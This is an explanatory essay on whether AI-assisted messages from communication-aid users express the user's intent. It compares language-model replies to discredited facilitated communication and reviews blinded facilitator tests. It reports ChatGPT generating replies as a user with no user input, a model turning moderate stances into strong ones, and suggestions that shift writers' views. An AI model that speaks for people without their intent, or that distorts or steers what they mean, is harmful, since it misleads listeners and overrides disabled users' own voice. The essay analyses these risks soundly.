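# Verifying Whether an AI-Assisted Message Expresses the User's Intent or the Assistant's

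## Communication aids, facilitated communication and language models

An AI-assisted message is one that software has helped its sender complete, expand or draft. Verifying it means finding out whether its content came from the sender or from the software, which can produce a fluent, plausible sentence that nobody meant. A friend who doubts an email can usually settle the matter by phoning the sender, but verification can be very hard when the sender cannot rely on speech. People in that position communicate mainly through a device, and if its software shaped a sentence, the listener may have little else to check the sentence against.

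The user is the person listeners attribute the message to. The partner is whoever the user is talking to. The assistant is the software that completes, expands or drafts what the user sends.

### Who uses communication aids, and how

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) includes all the methods and devices that people use when they cannot rely on speech, from manual signs and boards of pictures or letters to computers with a synthetic voice. A communication aid is a device or app that speaks or displays what its user selects or types. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), covers people who have had cerebral palsy, autism or an intellectual disability since early childhood, as well as people who spoke for decades before losing speech to a stroke, a brain injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis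 (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease). It also covers patients with a breathing tube, who may need help for only a few days. ASHA cites an estimate that about 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC. Far fewer have a powered device. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 0.5% of the population needs some kind of AAC, but a survey of service providers found that they knew of only 0.0155%, about one person in 6,500, with a powered aid.

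These histories affect what there is to verify. An adult with ALS often knows what they want to say and lacks only a quick way to say it. A child who is still learning language through the aid may have no finished thought to express, as Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*.

The screen of an aid may show letters, whole words, or graphic symbols for people who do not read. In some systems, each symbol has several meanings and a short sequence of symbols selects a word. In ASHA's example, a frog followed by a rainbow means "green". Spelling allows the most freedom but requires literacy and time, so many aids rely on words and phrases stored by a designer or someone supporting the user, as they did long before they included AI.

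Users select items in one of two ways. In direct selection, they touch the item, look at it while a camera tracks their eyes, or steer a cursor with their head. In scanning, the device highlights items one after another, and the user operates a switch when the right one comes up. Almost any reliable movement can work a switch, including a blink or a puff of air. A partner can also scan by reading out letters until the user nods.

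Communicating with these aids is slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts speech at over 150 words a minute and some aided typing at about 2. *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* (Koester and Arthanat) pools the results of 39 studies. On a physical keyboard, 164 people with physical impairments averaged 12.5 words a minute. With an on-screen keyboard and a cursor, 52 people averaged 4.2. The 34 people who typed by scanning averaged 1.7, ranging from about 0.5 to 6.5. The studies include hardly anyone who typed by eye gaze. At 1.7 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes about six minutes, compared with four seconds in speech.

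Griffiths and colleagues describe aided conversation as mostly responsive, with turns of one or two words, because users shorten their sentences to make up for the time it takes to compose them. This works for ordering coffee, since the user can store the order in advance and the café expects it. Telling a friend about the weekend is harder, because the conversation may have changed topic by the time the user has spelled out a remark. Frisch and colleagues add that the slowness can lead conversation partners to form a poor opinion of the user. These are good reasons to want software that predicts what the user wants to say. Griffiths and colleagues are wary of such software, but accept that people in the AAC field seem to welcome the prospect.

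### Facilitated communication

People questioned whether messages spelled on letterboards were the disabled person's own long before AI assistants existed. In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. Simpson and Myles (1995), in *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities*, trace the method to Rosemary Crossley, who worked at an institution in Melbourne, Australia, in the 1970s. Crossley supported the index finger of Anne McDonald, a resident with cerebral palsy whom the staff thought profoundly intellectually disabled, and reported that McDonald could then read and write by pointing to letters. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw a demonstration in Australia in 1988 and took the method to schools in Syracuse, New York.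 He published an enthusiastic article in 1990, and within a few years FC had spread through the United States, particularly among autistic children. In theory, the facilitator only steadies the arm and checks impulsive movements. Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), who defend FC in *Perspective*, stress that the support was meant to fade as the typist improved. Blinded tests found that the facilitators were unknowingly writing the messages. Later variants, known as letterboard methods, include the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. The main difference, according to ASHA's 2018 position statement *Rapid Prompting Method*, is that the helper typically holds the board, often moving it, instead of guiding the speller's hand, and prompts by voice, touch or other means, such as ripping paper.

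FC convinced many of the people closest to it. *Facilitated Communication Under New Scrutiny* (Viadero, 1993) reported that parents and educators said children had typed things the adults had no way of knowing. It also reported at least 22 cases since 1990 in which typed messages accused a parent or someone else close to the child of sexual abuse. Who chose the letters therefore mattered both to families who believed they were conversing with a son or daughter and to families who could lose custody because of a typed accusation.

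Griffiths and colleagues apply this history to AI through casuistry, a method in ethics that judges a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already judged. They argue that software, or whoever set it up, takes the facilitator's role when it supplies the content of a user's message. They do not make this criticism of every aid that contains a language model.

With an AI assistant, the doubt arises at a different point than in facilitated communication (FC). ASHA's *Facilitated Communication*, also from 2018, calls FC a discredited technique that nobody should use, but it explicitly does not cover independent typing without a facilitator's influence. Someone who uses an eye tracker alone, with no one touching their arm or holding a board, is typing independently in that sense. If an assistant then turns their selections into a sentence, it may be clear that the user made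 the selections but quite unclear whether the sentence expresses what they meant.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible word, or in most models each piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network, a large mathematical function, until its predictions come close to the actual next words in an enormous body of writing. To produce a sentence, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

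Communication aids used prediction long before large language models, relying on counts of short word sequences. Frisch and colleagues report that large language models predict letters and words better, and they expect more from these models than next-word prediction. A large model can generate whole sentences from much more of the user's earlier writing, along with a transcript of the talk in the room, suggestions from the conversation partner, or a camera's view of the surroundings. Generating whole sentences has been an aim of AAC research since at least the early 1990s.

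The model was trained on text from a very large number of people, and Griffiths and colleagues observe that the user is not one of them. Most of that text is written language by people without disabilities. The model has no information about the user unless someone supplies it. It will still produce a reply, because for any question some continuation is more likely than the rest. How much the user's own input changes that continuation varies between systems.

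Suppose a friend asks the user, "Do you want to go on Friday?" An assistant can help with the answer to four degrees.

1. It can complete a word. The user types "Fr", the aid shows "Friday", and the user selects it or goes on typing. The saving in time is real but uneven. In one study in Koester and Arthanat's review, nine people who typed by scanning reached 2.7 words a minute with word prediction and 1.5 without it, but only in a revised configuration of their aids. In the original configuration prediction made no difference.
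2. It can offer whole replies. The aid shows "Yes, I'd love to!", "Sorry, I can't make it" and "What time?", and the user picks one. A single selection then does the work of a dozen or more.
3. It can expand a few typed words into a sentence. The user types "yes mum drive" and the aid proposes "Yes, Friday works for me, and my mum can drive us." The user supplied most of the content here, but "us" is a guess. Perhaps the mother can take the user and nobody else, or perhaps she is the one who needs driving.
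4. It can answer the partner with no input from the user at all. The aid picks up the friend's question, generates a reply and speaks it.

The list is ordered from the smallest intervention to the largest, but the user's contribution does not shrink steadily along it. Someone who types three words for the assistant to expand has contributed more to the message than someone who picks the top reply from a menu.

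Griffiths and colleagues tried out automatic answering by typing a partner's side of a chat into ChatGPT and having it reply as the user. When the partner complained about the rain and asked, "Did you see we are going out Friday?", ChatGPT agreed that rain was dreary, replied yes, and added that the plans sounded exciting. The exchange could pass for a good chat, but the "yes" meant that the user had seen the plan, when no user was involved. In a second trial, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield, an English town, who liked Marvel comics and Manchester City football club, and it produced friendly remarks about all of these. A relative or carer could have written that profile and included mistaken beliefs about the user, so a reply full of the right personal details may show only that somebody entered them. These trials are illustrations, not experiments, since no user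 or communication aid took part, but they show how little input a convincing reply requires.

Lingraphica's *Leveraging AI in AAC to Improve Conversations* (2026) describes Conversations, an app already in use on the company's communication aids that combines reply suggestions with expansion. The app transcribes the talk around the user and suggests several replies based on each remark and those before it. The user can choose one immediately, or first add keywords or select an intent, such as agreeing or asking a question. If no reply is suitable, the user can press "regenerate" for a new set, and the app treats that press as further information about the kind of answer the user wants. The app also suggests keywords, so the user can steer the assistant with words that the assistant proposed.

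### The Friday question

The friend again asks, "Do you want to go on Friday?", but this time the user's device builds replies from the live conversation. The user, who types by scanning with one switch, has entered nothing yet when the device offers "Yes, I'd love to!" at the top of the screen. The user operates the switch, and the device speaks the sentence in a cheerful voice.

The friend hears the same four words whether or not the user meant them. The user may have wanted to say exactly that, in which case the assistant saved several minutes of work without losing any meaning. But the user may have wanted to say "Yes, but only if we're home by nine", and chosen the closest option on the screen because the full reply would take nearly five minutes to spell at the average scanning speed. The user may also have moved a moment late and selected the wrong line, or not followed the question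 and pressed the switch because something had appeared.

One could check a speaking friend's reply by asking, "Are you sure?" Here the device transcribes that question too and suggests a likely answer, and it can generate "Of course, can't wait!" as easily as it generated the first reply. Most people who use aids also communicate by gaze, gesture and whatever speech they have, so a partner who knows the user well may notice reluctance in their expression. A new acquaintance, or a doctor with a ten-minute appointment, may miss it. What evidence would then show whether the friend has heard the user's answer or the device's?

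## What makes a message the user's own

Whether the friend heard the user's answer depends partly on what makes an answer the user's. The word "author" covers several roles that one person usually fills, but they can be divided when an assistant helps. Suppose the user accepts the assistant's expansion of "yes mum drive", which promises the friend a lift on Friday. The assistant chose nearly all of the words, and the device produced the sound. The user supplied most of the content, though not the offer of a lift. The user also decided to send the message and will be responsible for it on Friday if the friend is waiting for a lift. "Who wrote it?" could refer to any of these five roles.

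### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman similarly divided the speaker into three roles in "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator produces the sound, sometimes with the help of a telephone or loudspeaker. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed by them. In most talk one person fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. An interpreter at a summit is the animator of a speech whose principal is the original speaker and whose author may be a third person.

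A communication aid easily fits the role of animator. The author's role is harder to assign, because Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words, and later accounts divide these differently. *Footing*, an encyclopedia entry (Gill, 2023), defines the author as the person who selects the words and the principal as the person whose ideas they express. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) defines the author as whoever constructs the words and sentences and the principal as whoever is socially responsible for them, which leaves no separate role for whoever supplied the content. These differences matter little when people speak for themselves, but they matter when an assistant expands "yes mum drive", because the user then selects the sentiments and the assistant selects the words. Goffman's scheme also has no role for whoever decides to send the message. A person who says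 a sentence aloud has already sent it, whereas a draft can stay on a screen until someone accepts or deletes it.

From here on, authorship means supplying the content. *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships* (Pease and Griffiths, 2026) uses the word similarly, for the source of a message's "originating thought". Wording still matters. Pease and Griffiths recall an early worry in AAC that word prediction was "putting words in people's mouths", and *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) counts staying recognizable as oneself as part of a user's agency in conversation, along with taking part on time and retaining authorship. If a user types "fine" and the device speaks "That sounds wonderful!", the message loses the user's manner of speaking. If they meant to sound unenthusiastic, it also loses some of the content.

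Pease and Griffiths focus mainly on what they call authentic voice, a person's sense that they made something intentionally and that it reflects who they are. They want designers to involve users throughout, fit each system to one person, and measure whether people feel they have expressed themselves authentically. That feeling is worth measuring, but it cannot establish where the content came from. Facilitators in FC sincerely felt that they were only steadying an arm. People's public claims of authorship can also differ from what they feel. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2023) found that people often did not feel they had authored AI-generated text but still declared that they had.

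Standing behind a message is therefore weak evidence of having supplied its content. Whether listeners may fairly hold a user to a message is a separate question. *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity* (Rainey, 2022) starts from the idea that people who speak through a brain implant need sufficient control over its output before anyone can consider them responsible for it.

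### A counterfactual definition

One useful definition is that a message expresses the user's intent to the extent that it would have changed if the user had meant something else and the assistant had had the same information. The change must also match what the user meant. If a faulty device swapped "yes" and "no", the message would still depend on what the user meant but wouldn't express it.

The model for this definition comes from the philosophy of perception. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asks what separates seeing from a hallucination that happens to be accurate. In one example, electrodes in a blind person's brain produce the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on the person's head reads above a threshold. By chance, a landscape like it lies ahead. The scene causes a matching experience, but the person does not see, because any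 scene that was bright enough would have caused the same experience. In Lewis's view, someone with a working prosthetic eye, made of a camera, a computer and electrodes, does see, because a different scene would have caused a different experience to match.

Lewis's idea suits communication aids because it allows any machinery, however strange or elaborate, provided that the message follows the user's intent. A definition that required users to choose every word would exclude people who speak through symbols or stored phrases.

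Let *i* be what the user means, *a* be everything the assistant has to go on apart from what the user enters for this message, and *m*(*i*, *a*) be the resulting message. The friend hears only this message, but the definition depends on what *m*(*j*, *a*) would have been for each different thing *j* that the user might have meant. The message fully expresses the user's intent if each of those other messages would have conveyed its own *j*, and does not express it at all if they would all have been identical to the message the friend heard. Most language models sample partly at random from likely continuations, so a strict test compares the probabilities of different messages.

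Holding *a* fixed matters because the user and the assistant may be reacting to the same thing. Suppose the friend complains about the rain. The user thinks "dreadful", and the device transcribes the complaint and generates "Dreadful, isn't it?" If the user had thought something else, it would probably have been because the friend had said something else, and then the device would have generated something else too. The thought and the sentence would vary together without either affecting the other. Lewis has a similar example, in which a computer predicts a person's hallucinations and lights up a screen to match them. The experience always matches the screen, but the person does not see the screen. To find out whether the user had any part in the reply about the rain, one has to keep the friend's remark the same and change only what the user thinks. A profile that the user's sister typed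 in also belongs to *a*. She would have written a different profile for a different person, but it stays the same when the user changes their mind.

Lewis says the degree of dependence varies with how wide a range of alternatives one considers, how many of them the person could tell apart, and how close the match is. A user who answers the Friday question from a short menu of replies can accept or refuse, but cannot add that they must be home by nine. Their message depends on whether they want to go but not on when they want to be back.

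*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measures partial dependence of this kind. The researchers gave a language model a debating proposition, such as raising fuel tax, and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument. A second call to the same model, which could see the argument and the proposition but not the assigned stance, then judged which stance the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. With GPT-5.4, the judged stance matched the assigned one 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The match rate was 99.6% for strong agreement but only 14.7% for moderate agreement, and the most common change was from a moderate stance to a strong one. The message depended heavily on which side the sender took but hardly at all on how strongly they held that view, so someone who mildly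 favoured a fuel tax would usually have sent an argument that read as strongly in favour. Some of the mismatch may come from the judging step, since a small comparison with human readers suggested that both writing and judging contribute.

A message can depend closely on its sender even if it has few words. Goodwin and Goodwin object that Goffman's scheme gives the speaker a rich mental life and reduces everyone else to points on a grid, which is unfair to people with little speech. They describe Chil, a man who could say only "yes", "no" and "and" after a stroke. When his daughter exclaims "Wow!" at a calendar of bird photographs, Chil looks at the picture before responding with enthusiastic syllables, though he could have echoed her at once. When the page turns, he responds afresh with a warm "yeah". Both responses are approving, so the evidence is in their timing and in where he looks,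 which suggest that he is reacting to the pictures and not just to his daughter.

### Speechwriters, interpreters and correct guesses

A head of state who tells a speechwriter what to announce, and strikes out whatever is wrong, supplies most of the speech's content even if few of the words are theirs. Had they wanted to announce a different policy, the speech would have been different. If they instead read out a script they have never seen, they are still the principal, because the speech commits them to what it says, but it would have been the same whatever they had wanted to announce.

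An interpreter chooses and speaks every word the audience hears, but the message is still the original speaker's as long as the interpretation follows what the speaker means. An interpreter who softens every insult still conveys the speaker's position, but the audience can no longer tell whether the speaker was rude.

Stored phrases work in much the same way if there are enough of them. A therapist may have written "Can I have a coffee, please?" months ago, but the request is the user's own if they would have picked another button when they wanted tea. Users can choose only from what the device contains, though. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the common words on many aids come from studies of typically developing children. If every stored phrase is polite, a listener can't infer a user's mood from their politeness.

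A reply that the device generates from the partner's speech alone is not the user's own at all, because the device would have produced the same reply if the user had been asleep.

A reply can correctly state what the user wants without expressing the user's intent. Suppose the friend asks about Friday, and the device says "Yes, I'd love to!" before the user has touched the switch. The user would in fact love to go, but the device would have said the same thing if they had been dreading the evening, so by the definition the message does not express their intent. Lewis's light meter fails in the same way. A long run of correct guesses would not change this. A man who always knows what his sister will have at a café gives the waiter good information when he says "She'll have the soup", but she has not ordered anything. Lewis notes that accurate hallucinations could continue for a long time without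 becoming sight, whereas a prosthetic eye with a loose wire gives real sight whenever the wire touches.

Many people will disagree with this verdict. The user got the message they wanted, several minutes sooner than they could have spelled it, and may be happy to call it their own. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020), which discusses brain implants that turn imagined speech into sound, supports this view. It argues that a user owns the output if its content represents them well enough for them to endorse it, and treats the user's causal part in producing it as a separate matter that bears on responsibility. This seems a reasonable account of what the user cares about, but it is less helpful to the friend, who wants to learn what the user wishes. The friend would have to find out whether the user endorses the "yes", and may have only the same device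 to ask through. A "yes" that the device would have produced regardless contains no information about the user beyond what the device already had.

A chance to cancel can make the message depend on the user's intent again, even if the user does nothing. This happens when, for example, the device displays its guess for five seconds before speaking and the user would have stopped a wrong one. The user must have read and understood the guess, and must have been able to reach the switch in time.

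The definition is most awkward when the user types every letter of a message and it still doesn't count as the user's own. Suppose an autocorrect changes any answer to a friend's invitation into "yes". The user wants to go and types "yes", so the software changes nothing, but the friend would have received "yes" even if the user had typed "no". Lewis considers a parallel case in which a censor stands ready to give someone a particular visual experience whatever the scene, but never has to act because the scene happens to produce that experience by itself. Lewis concludes that this is not seeing, because the person has no capacity to tell one scene from another, though he admits that it is tempting to call it seeing. The same answer is right for the friend, who can learn nothing from a "yes" that would have arrived anyway, but it is hard on the user, who did everything a writer does. The definition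 is about what a listener can rely on, and it is a poor guide to who deserves credit for composing a message.

### Intent that forms during composition

Maslen and Rainey doubt that users usually have a definite meaning in mind before they speak, as the discussion so far has assumed. People often speak from what the two call hazy intentions. They know they want to agree, or to dispute a point, without having any words in mind, and sometimes they find out what they want to say by saying it. This makes it hard to judge whether a speech implant's output was what the user meant, because there was no finished sentence beforehand to compare it with. It is even harder when a language model fills in the gaps.

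A vague intention can still be definite about some things. Someone who wants to dispute a point may not have chosen any words yet, but a sentence that concedes the point would be wrong. The counterfactual question should therefore be about what the user had decided, in this case whether the message would have been different if the user had wanted to concede. Details the user had not decided are the assistant's additions, and they are neither faithful nor unfaithful because there was no intention for them to match.

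*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tobias Weinberg, its lead author and a full-time AAC user, spent three months with an assistant trained on seven months of his own messages. Once, when he was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the assistant proposed "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted the phrase because it was accurate and helpful, although he had not initially intended to say it. He knew the study and would presumably have ignored a completion that got it wrong, so the sentence depended on his knowledge even though the idea of mentioning the analysis came from the software.

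It is more troubling if a suggestion changes what the user means. Weinberg noticed the model gradually pulling his conversations towards familiar patterns and vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the writers' own views. The message then matches the user's intent when it is sent, but only because the intent followed the suggestion. To avoid counting that as expression, the definition has to use the user's intent from before the suggestion appeared. If the user had no view then, there is no earlier intent to compare the message with, though the user may afterwards sincerely hold the view the assistant helped to form.

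Children who are still learning language through an aid are often in this position. Griffiths and colleagues say that these children need two kinds of extra time. "Micro" time is the time they need within a conversation to produce something they already want to say. "Macro" time is the time and experience they need to work out what they think, especially about opinions as opposed to basic wants. A faster device helps only with the need for micro time.

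Their example is a speech and language therapist talking with a child about a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, who the story is about, and who is in the photo, and the child selects "nervous", "me" and "Mom". The child may have had no story ready when the conversation began, but could have made each selection differently, which would have changed the story. If an assistant turned the same selections into "I was nervous, but Mom came with me and I felt better," the child would have told a story with an ending that nobody asked them about. With a child like this, it makes more sense to apply the definition to each selection than to the finished narrative.

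Griffiths and colleagues overstate their case when they add that a language model could not achieve this level of joint construction, since current models can look at a photograph and ask who is in it. But their worry about language learning does not depend on that claim. If the assistant supplies an adult's sentence when the therapist would have asked a question, the child misses a chance to decide what they think.

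### How far the comparison with facilitated communication holds

The definition also helps in judging the case-based argument of Griffiths and colleagues, which takes FC as its precedent. Bodies such as the American Psychological Association advise against FC or prohibit it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in communication aids are relevantly similar, because the device or another person, knowingly or not, prompts the message, and listeners take it to be the user's. They conclude that those uses carry the same ethical risk, that a message may contain none of the user's content or, worse, may contain someone else's.

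The two ChatGPT trials are meant to support the claim of similarity. In the automatic chat, the partner's remarks were the only input. In the trial with the profile of the woman from Mansfield, the only input after the profile was the word "next", typed repeatedly, and each "next" produced another friendly remark. Both trials score zero by the counterfactual definition, since nothing the user might have meant could have changed a word. The profile trial is closer to FC because it presents one person's beliefs about the user as the user's own speech, whereas no one had supplied any beliefs about the user in the automatic chat.

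The method's weak point is the choice of precedent. An assistant also resembles an interpreter or a speechwriter, both of which people accept. It resembles word prediction too, which once drew the complaint about putting words in people's mouths and is now an ordinary feature of communication aids. The obvious test for choosing among these comparisons is whether the message follows the user's intent, but that varies between systems and even between messages. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this variation, distinguishing a user who understands and chooses a generated message from one who does not understand what the device is saying.

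For the first kind of user, AI assistance bears only a weak likeness to FC, because someone who can read a draft can reject it. People who typed through FC could object in words only through the same facilitator. During two hours at an airport, Weinberg received 130 suggestions, rejected all of them and typed what he needed himself. But he averaged about 31 words a minute without suggestions, so he lost little by ignoring a bad one. For someone who types by scanning, rejecting a draft that is nearly right can mean several minutes of work, and a child who cannot yet read cannot check the draft at all. Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments.

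Engineers can also test software more thoroughly than experimenters can test a facilitator. Experimenters can try to stop a facilitator from seeing or hearing something, but an engineer can delete the friend's question from the assistant's input. A facilitator remembers the last trial and may behave differently in the next, whereas an engineer can restore the same model, transcript, profile and random settings, and rerun the software with different input from the user. If the maker has kept the logs and the exact version of the model, this shows directly what the assistant would have produced from other input, but not what the user would have entered had they meant something else. For example, a user who presses the switch whenever a new line appears would have sent "Yes, I'd love to!" on Friday whatever they wanted, and rerunning the software could not reveal that.

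## Blinded tests of facilitated communication

Facilitators sincerely believed that the disabled person chose the letters, so asking them could not establish who did. Experimenters therefore controlled what each facilitator knew and compared the typed messages with what the facilitator and the disabled person had each seen.

### Why sincere helpers could not tell

In 1992 Janyce Boynton was facilitating for Betsy Wheaton, a girl in Maine, when the typed messages began to allege abuse. The authorities removed Betsy from her home, and a judge ordered controlled testing of the method. According to Let's Talk Neurosense, a newsletter that later interviewed Boynton, the tests showed that the allegations were not Betsy's and that Boynton had unknowingly influenced them.

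In The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016), Boynton described the mistake as a self-reinforcing "circle." A facilitator comes to feel that she is the only person the user trusts, grows protective, and starts to wonder whether someone has hurt the user. If the letters then spell an accusation, she takes it as the user's testimony and becomes more alarmed, which affects what she expects to read next.

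This is one person's recollection, and Boynton might have been unusually suggestible. But *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues, 1998) found that ordinary students readily make the same mistake. The researchers taught 40 college students to facilitate, using a commercial training videotape, and introduced each of them to a woman who was working for the researchers but whom they described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. All 40 students produced messages that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her with everything. Yet 89% produced answers that matched information the students had received, most of which the woman did not know. Telling students about the controversy over FC made no difference.

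An ideomotor response is a small movement that people make unintentionally because they are thinking of it. In a common demonstration, someone holds a pendulum by its string and imagines it swinging, and it starts to swing although they do not feel themselves pushing. The students whose pendulums responded more also tended to produce more of these messages.

According to *Controlled Studies*, a study-by-study list on a website run by critics of FC, Kezuka (1997) measured force with a strain gauge while a facilitator and a disabled person typed together, and found that the facilitator used force to give cues around the correct key. In further trials, touch alone was enough to guide volunteers who had no disability. Kezuka also saw cues that needed no touch. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* quotes Kezuka's observations that the helper's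 fingers moved above the chart, their head wavered, and their eyes stopped near the right answer. Such cues could matter for letterboard methods, in which the helper usually does not touch the speller.

However, ideomotor movements are generally slight and brief, and Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, doubted that such movements could account for long, complicated messages. They proposed that facilitators choose letters by the same mental processes as any ordinary action and then misjudge whose action it was. If so, a facilitator's knowledge might influence the typing even when the facilitator is trying to keep it out.

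To test for such leakage, Wegner and colleagues asked 64 Harvard students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Random answers would be right about half the time. The students were right on 82% of easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and 54% of obscure ones. The researchers then offered another group a chance to win $50 for the most random answers. These students were right as often as students without the offer, but they thought 52% of their answers were correct when 64% were.

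The next experiments were closer to FC. Each of 19 students rested two fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and a partner laid two fingers on top. The researchers asked the student to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and press the key the partner would have pressed. Both wore headphones, but the partner, who was working for the researchers, heard no questions. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. The partner had no influence over the answers, but every student credited the partner with some, and the average was 36%.

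Wegner and colleagues then showed 66 students a film that either favoured FC or debunked it. Students who saw the favourable film credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% among those who saw the debunking film. They were also more inclined to say they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before responding. The films did not affect how many answers were correct. In a final experiment, some students only tried to empathize with the partner, without touching them. These students got 94% of the easy questions right and credited the partner with 32% of the influence.

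These students answered yes-or-no questions for a partner without a disability, which is much simpler than typing a paragraph for a child. The researchers had also presented FC as something that might work, which they acknowledge encouraged students to credit the partner with the answers. The experiments explain how a sincere facilitator could be wrong, but to learn whether facilitators actually were wrong, researchers had to test disabled users with their usual facilitators.

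### How a message-passing test works

In a message-passing test, an experimenter gives the user information that the facilitator lacks and asks the user to convey it. A full version has five steps.

1. The experimenter chooses items that the user should recognize, such as pictures of everyday objects. The set must be varied enough that the facilitator cannot easily guess the next one.
2. In the open condition, the user and the facilitator both see the item. If the pair type its name, the experimenter knows that they can produce the right answer with this board, in this room, on this kind of task.
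3. In the blinded condition, only the user sees the item.
4. In the false-cue condition, the user sees one item and the facilitator sees another, and neither knows that the items differ.
5. Someone who does not know which condition an answer came from decides whether it is correct.

The blinded condition applies the counterfactual definition by changing what the user has to report without informing the facilitator. If the messages change with the user's pictures, the information must have come from the user, unless the facilitator guessed or peeked or someone else leaked it. The open condition cannot establish this by itself, because if the user and the facilitator both see a cup, either of them would type "cup".

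A failed blinded trial is harder to interpret. Suppose the user is looking at a cup, the facilitator has seen nothing, and the letters come out as nonsense. There could be many reasons. The user may not know the word, may not feel like answering, or may be nervous. The facilitator may be hesitant because they do not know what to expect. In any of these cases, the user might still write their own messages at other times.

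Now suppose the facilitator has seen a picture of a bus, the user has not, and the pair type "bus". A nervous or unwilling user might type nothing or the wrong word, but only the facilitator could have supplied "bus". The false cue therefore provides positive evidence that the facilitator wrote the message, whereas a blank or an unrelated word would show only that the user's answer had not come through.

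One false-cue trial cannot rule out that the facilitator takes over only when the user falls silent and that the user writes the rest, as a defender of FC could argue. But if facilitators do not notice when they take over, neither they nor readers can tell which messages are the user's. Over a long series of trials, a user who writes some of the messages should also correctly name some of the pictures that only they were shown.

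### The O.D. Heck study

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) ran such a series at O.D. Heck, an institution in New York State with a programme for autistic people. According to the abstract reproduced in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, they tested the programme's 12 most competent producers of FC, all residents, along with nine people who facilitated for them and were committed to the method.

The residents looked at pictures of familiar objects and tried to type the names. In some trials they typed alone, in some they typed with a facilitator who had not seen the picture, and in others the facilitator also saw a picture, either the same one or a different one. A T-shaped screen kept each person from seeing the other's picture.

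None of the residents could do the task alone. Across 180 trials, no resident clearly named a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the resident and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct answers named the facilitator's picture. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining what the residents typed.

These were the programme's best users, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the result. But they all came from one institution, so a defender could still argue that FC worked for people elsewhere.

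### Every user in two Finnish schools

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to answer that objection by testing every pupil who regularly used FC in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The 11 pupils, aged 7 to 15, attended two schools and had used FC for one to three years. All had a diagnosis of autism, Down syndrome or severe to profound intellectual disability. Based on the typed messages, school staff considered six of them to be of normal or superior intelligence.

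In a pilot, most of these pupils produced full sentences. When the researcher asked one boy why he did not facilitate with everyone, the reply was that not everyone could do it and he wanted people to understand him correctly. The answer was plausible, but the facilitator could have written it just as easily. Oddly, all the pupils who used FC typed their diagnosis and their mother's name, but only one typed the father's name and none typed their own birthday.

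The main test had several tasks, which differed in what the facilitator knew. In the object-naming task, for example, the researcher took a toy car or a ball out of a cloth bag while the facilitator either watched or sat with closed eyes.

| Task | What the facilitator knew | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming unfamiliar objects | Saw the object | 33 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | Did not see the object | 1 of 41 |
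| Naming familiar objects again | Saw the object | 30 of 36 |
| Naming pictures | Saw different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | Saw a loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Reading words | Saw the same words | 18 of 28 |
| Reading words | Saw different words | 2 of 72 |
| Writing the pupil's own name | Knew the name but could not see the board | 0 of 8 |

In total, the pairs gave 81 correct answers out of 100 when the facilitator knew the answer and could see the board, and 3 out of 190 otherwise. The familiar objects make the cleanest comparison. The pairs almost always failed to name a ball or a toy car when only the pupil saw it, but usually succeeded a little later when the facilitator saw it too, so the difficulty of the objects cannot explain the difference.

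The false cues showed that facilitators were supplying words. In the 72 reading trials where the pupil and facilitator saw different words, the pair typed the facilitator's word in 35 and the pupil's word, at least in part, in two. In the picture-naming task, the pupils saw a car, a train, a cup and a glass, while the facilitators saw pictures that included a man at a bus stop. One pupil's answer was "bus, person stands at the bus stop".

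The facilitator's word also appeared more often when the pupil had seen the same word, in 64% of 28 trials compared with 49% of the 72 trials in which the words differed. With so few trials, this difference could easily be chance. If the pupils had really contributed, more of their own words should also have appeared when the words differed.

In the picture-description task, the facilitator had a true but vague clue. For a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". Answers included "girl sleeps", "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". Nobody mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The last answer came from a seven-year-old boy who did not resist the facilitator's guidance and typed fast, in perfect sentences. A psychologist had credited him with superior intelligence and a photographic memory. Saloviita and colleagues suggest that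 his acceptance of guidance made it easier for the facilitator to write.

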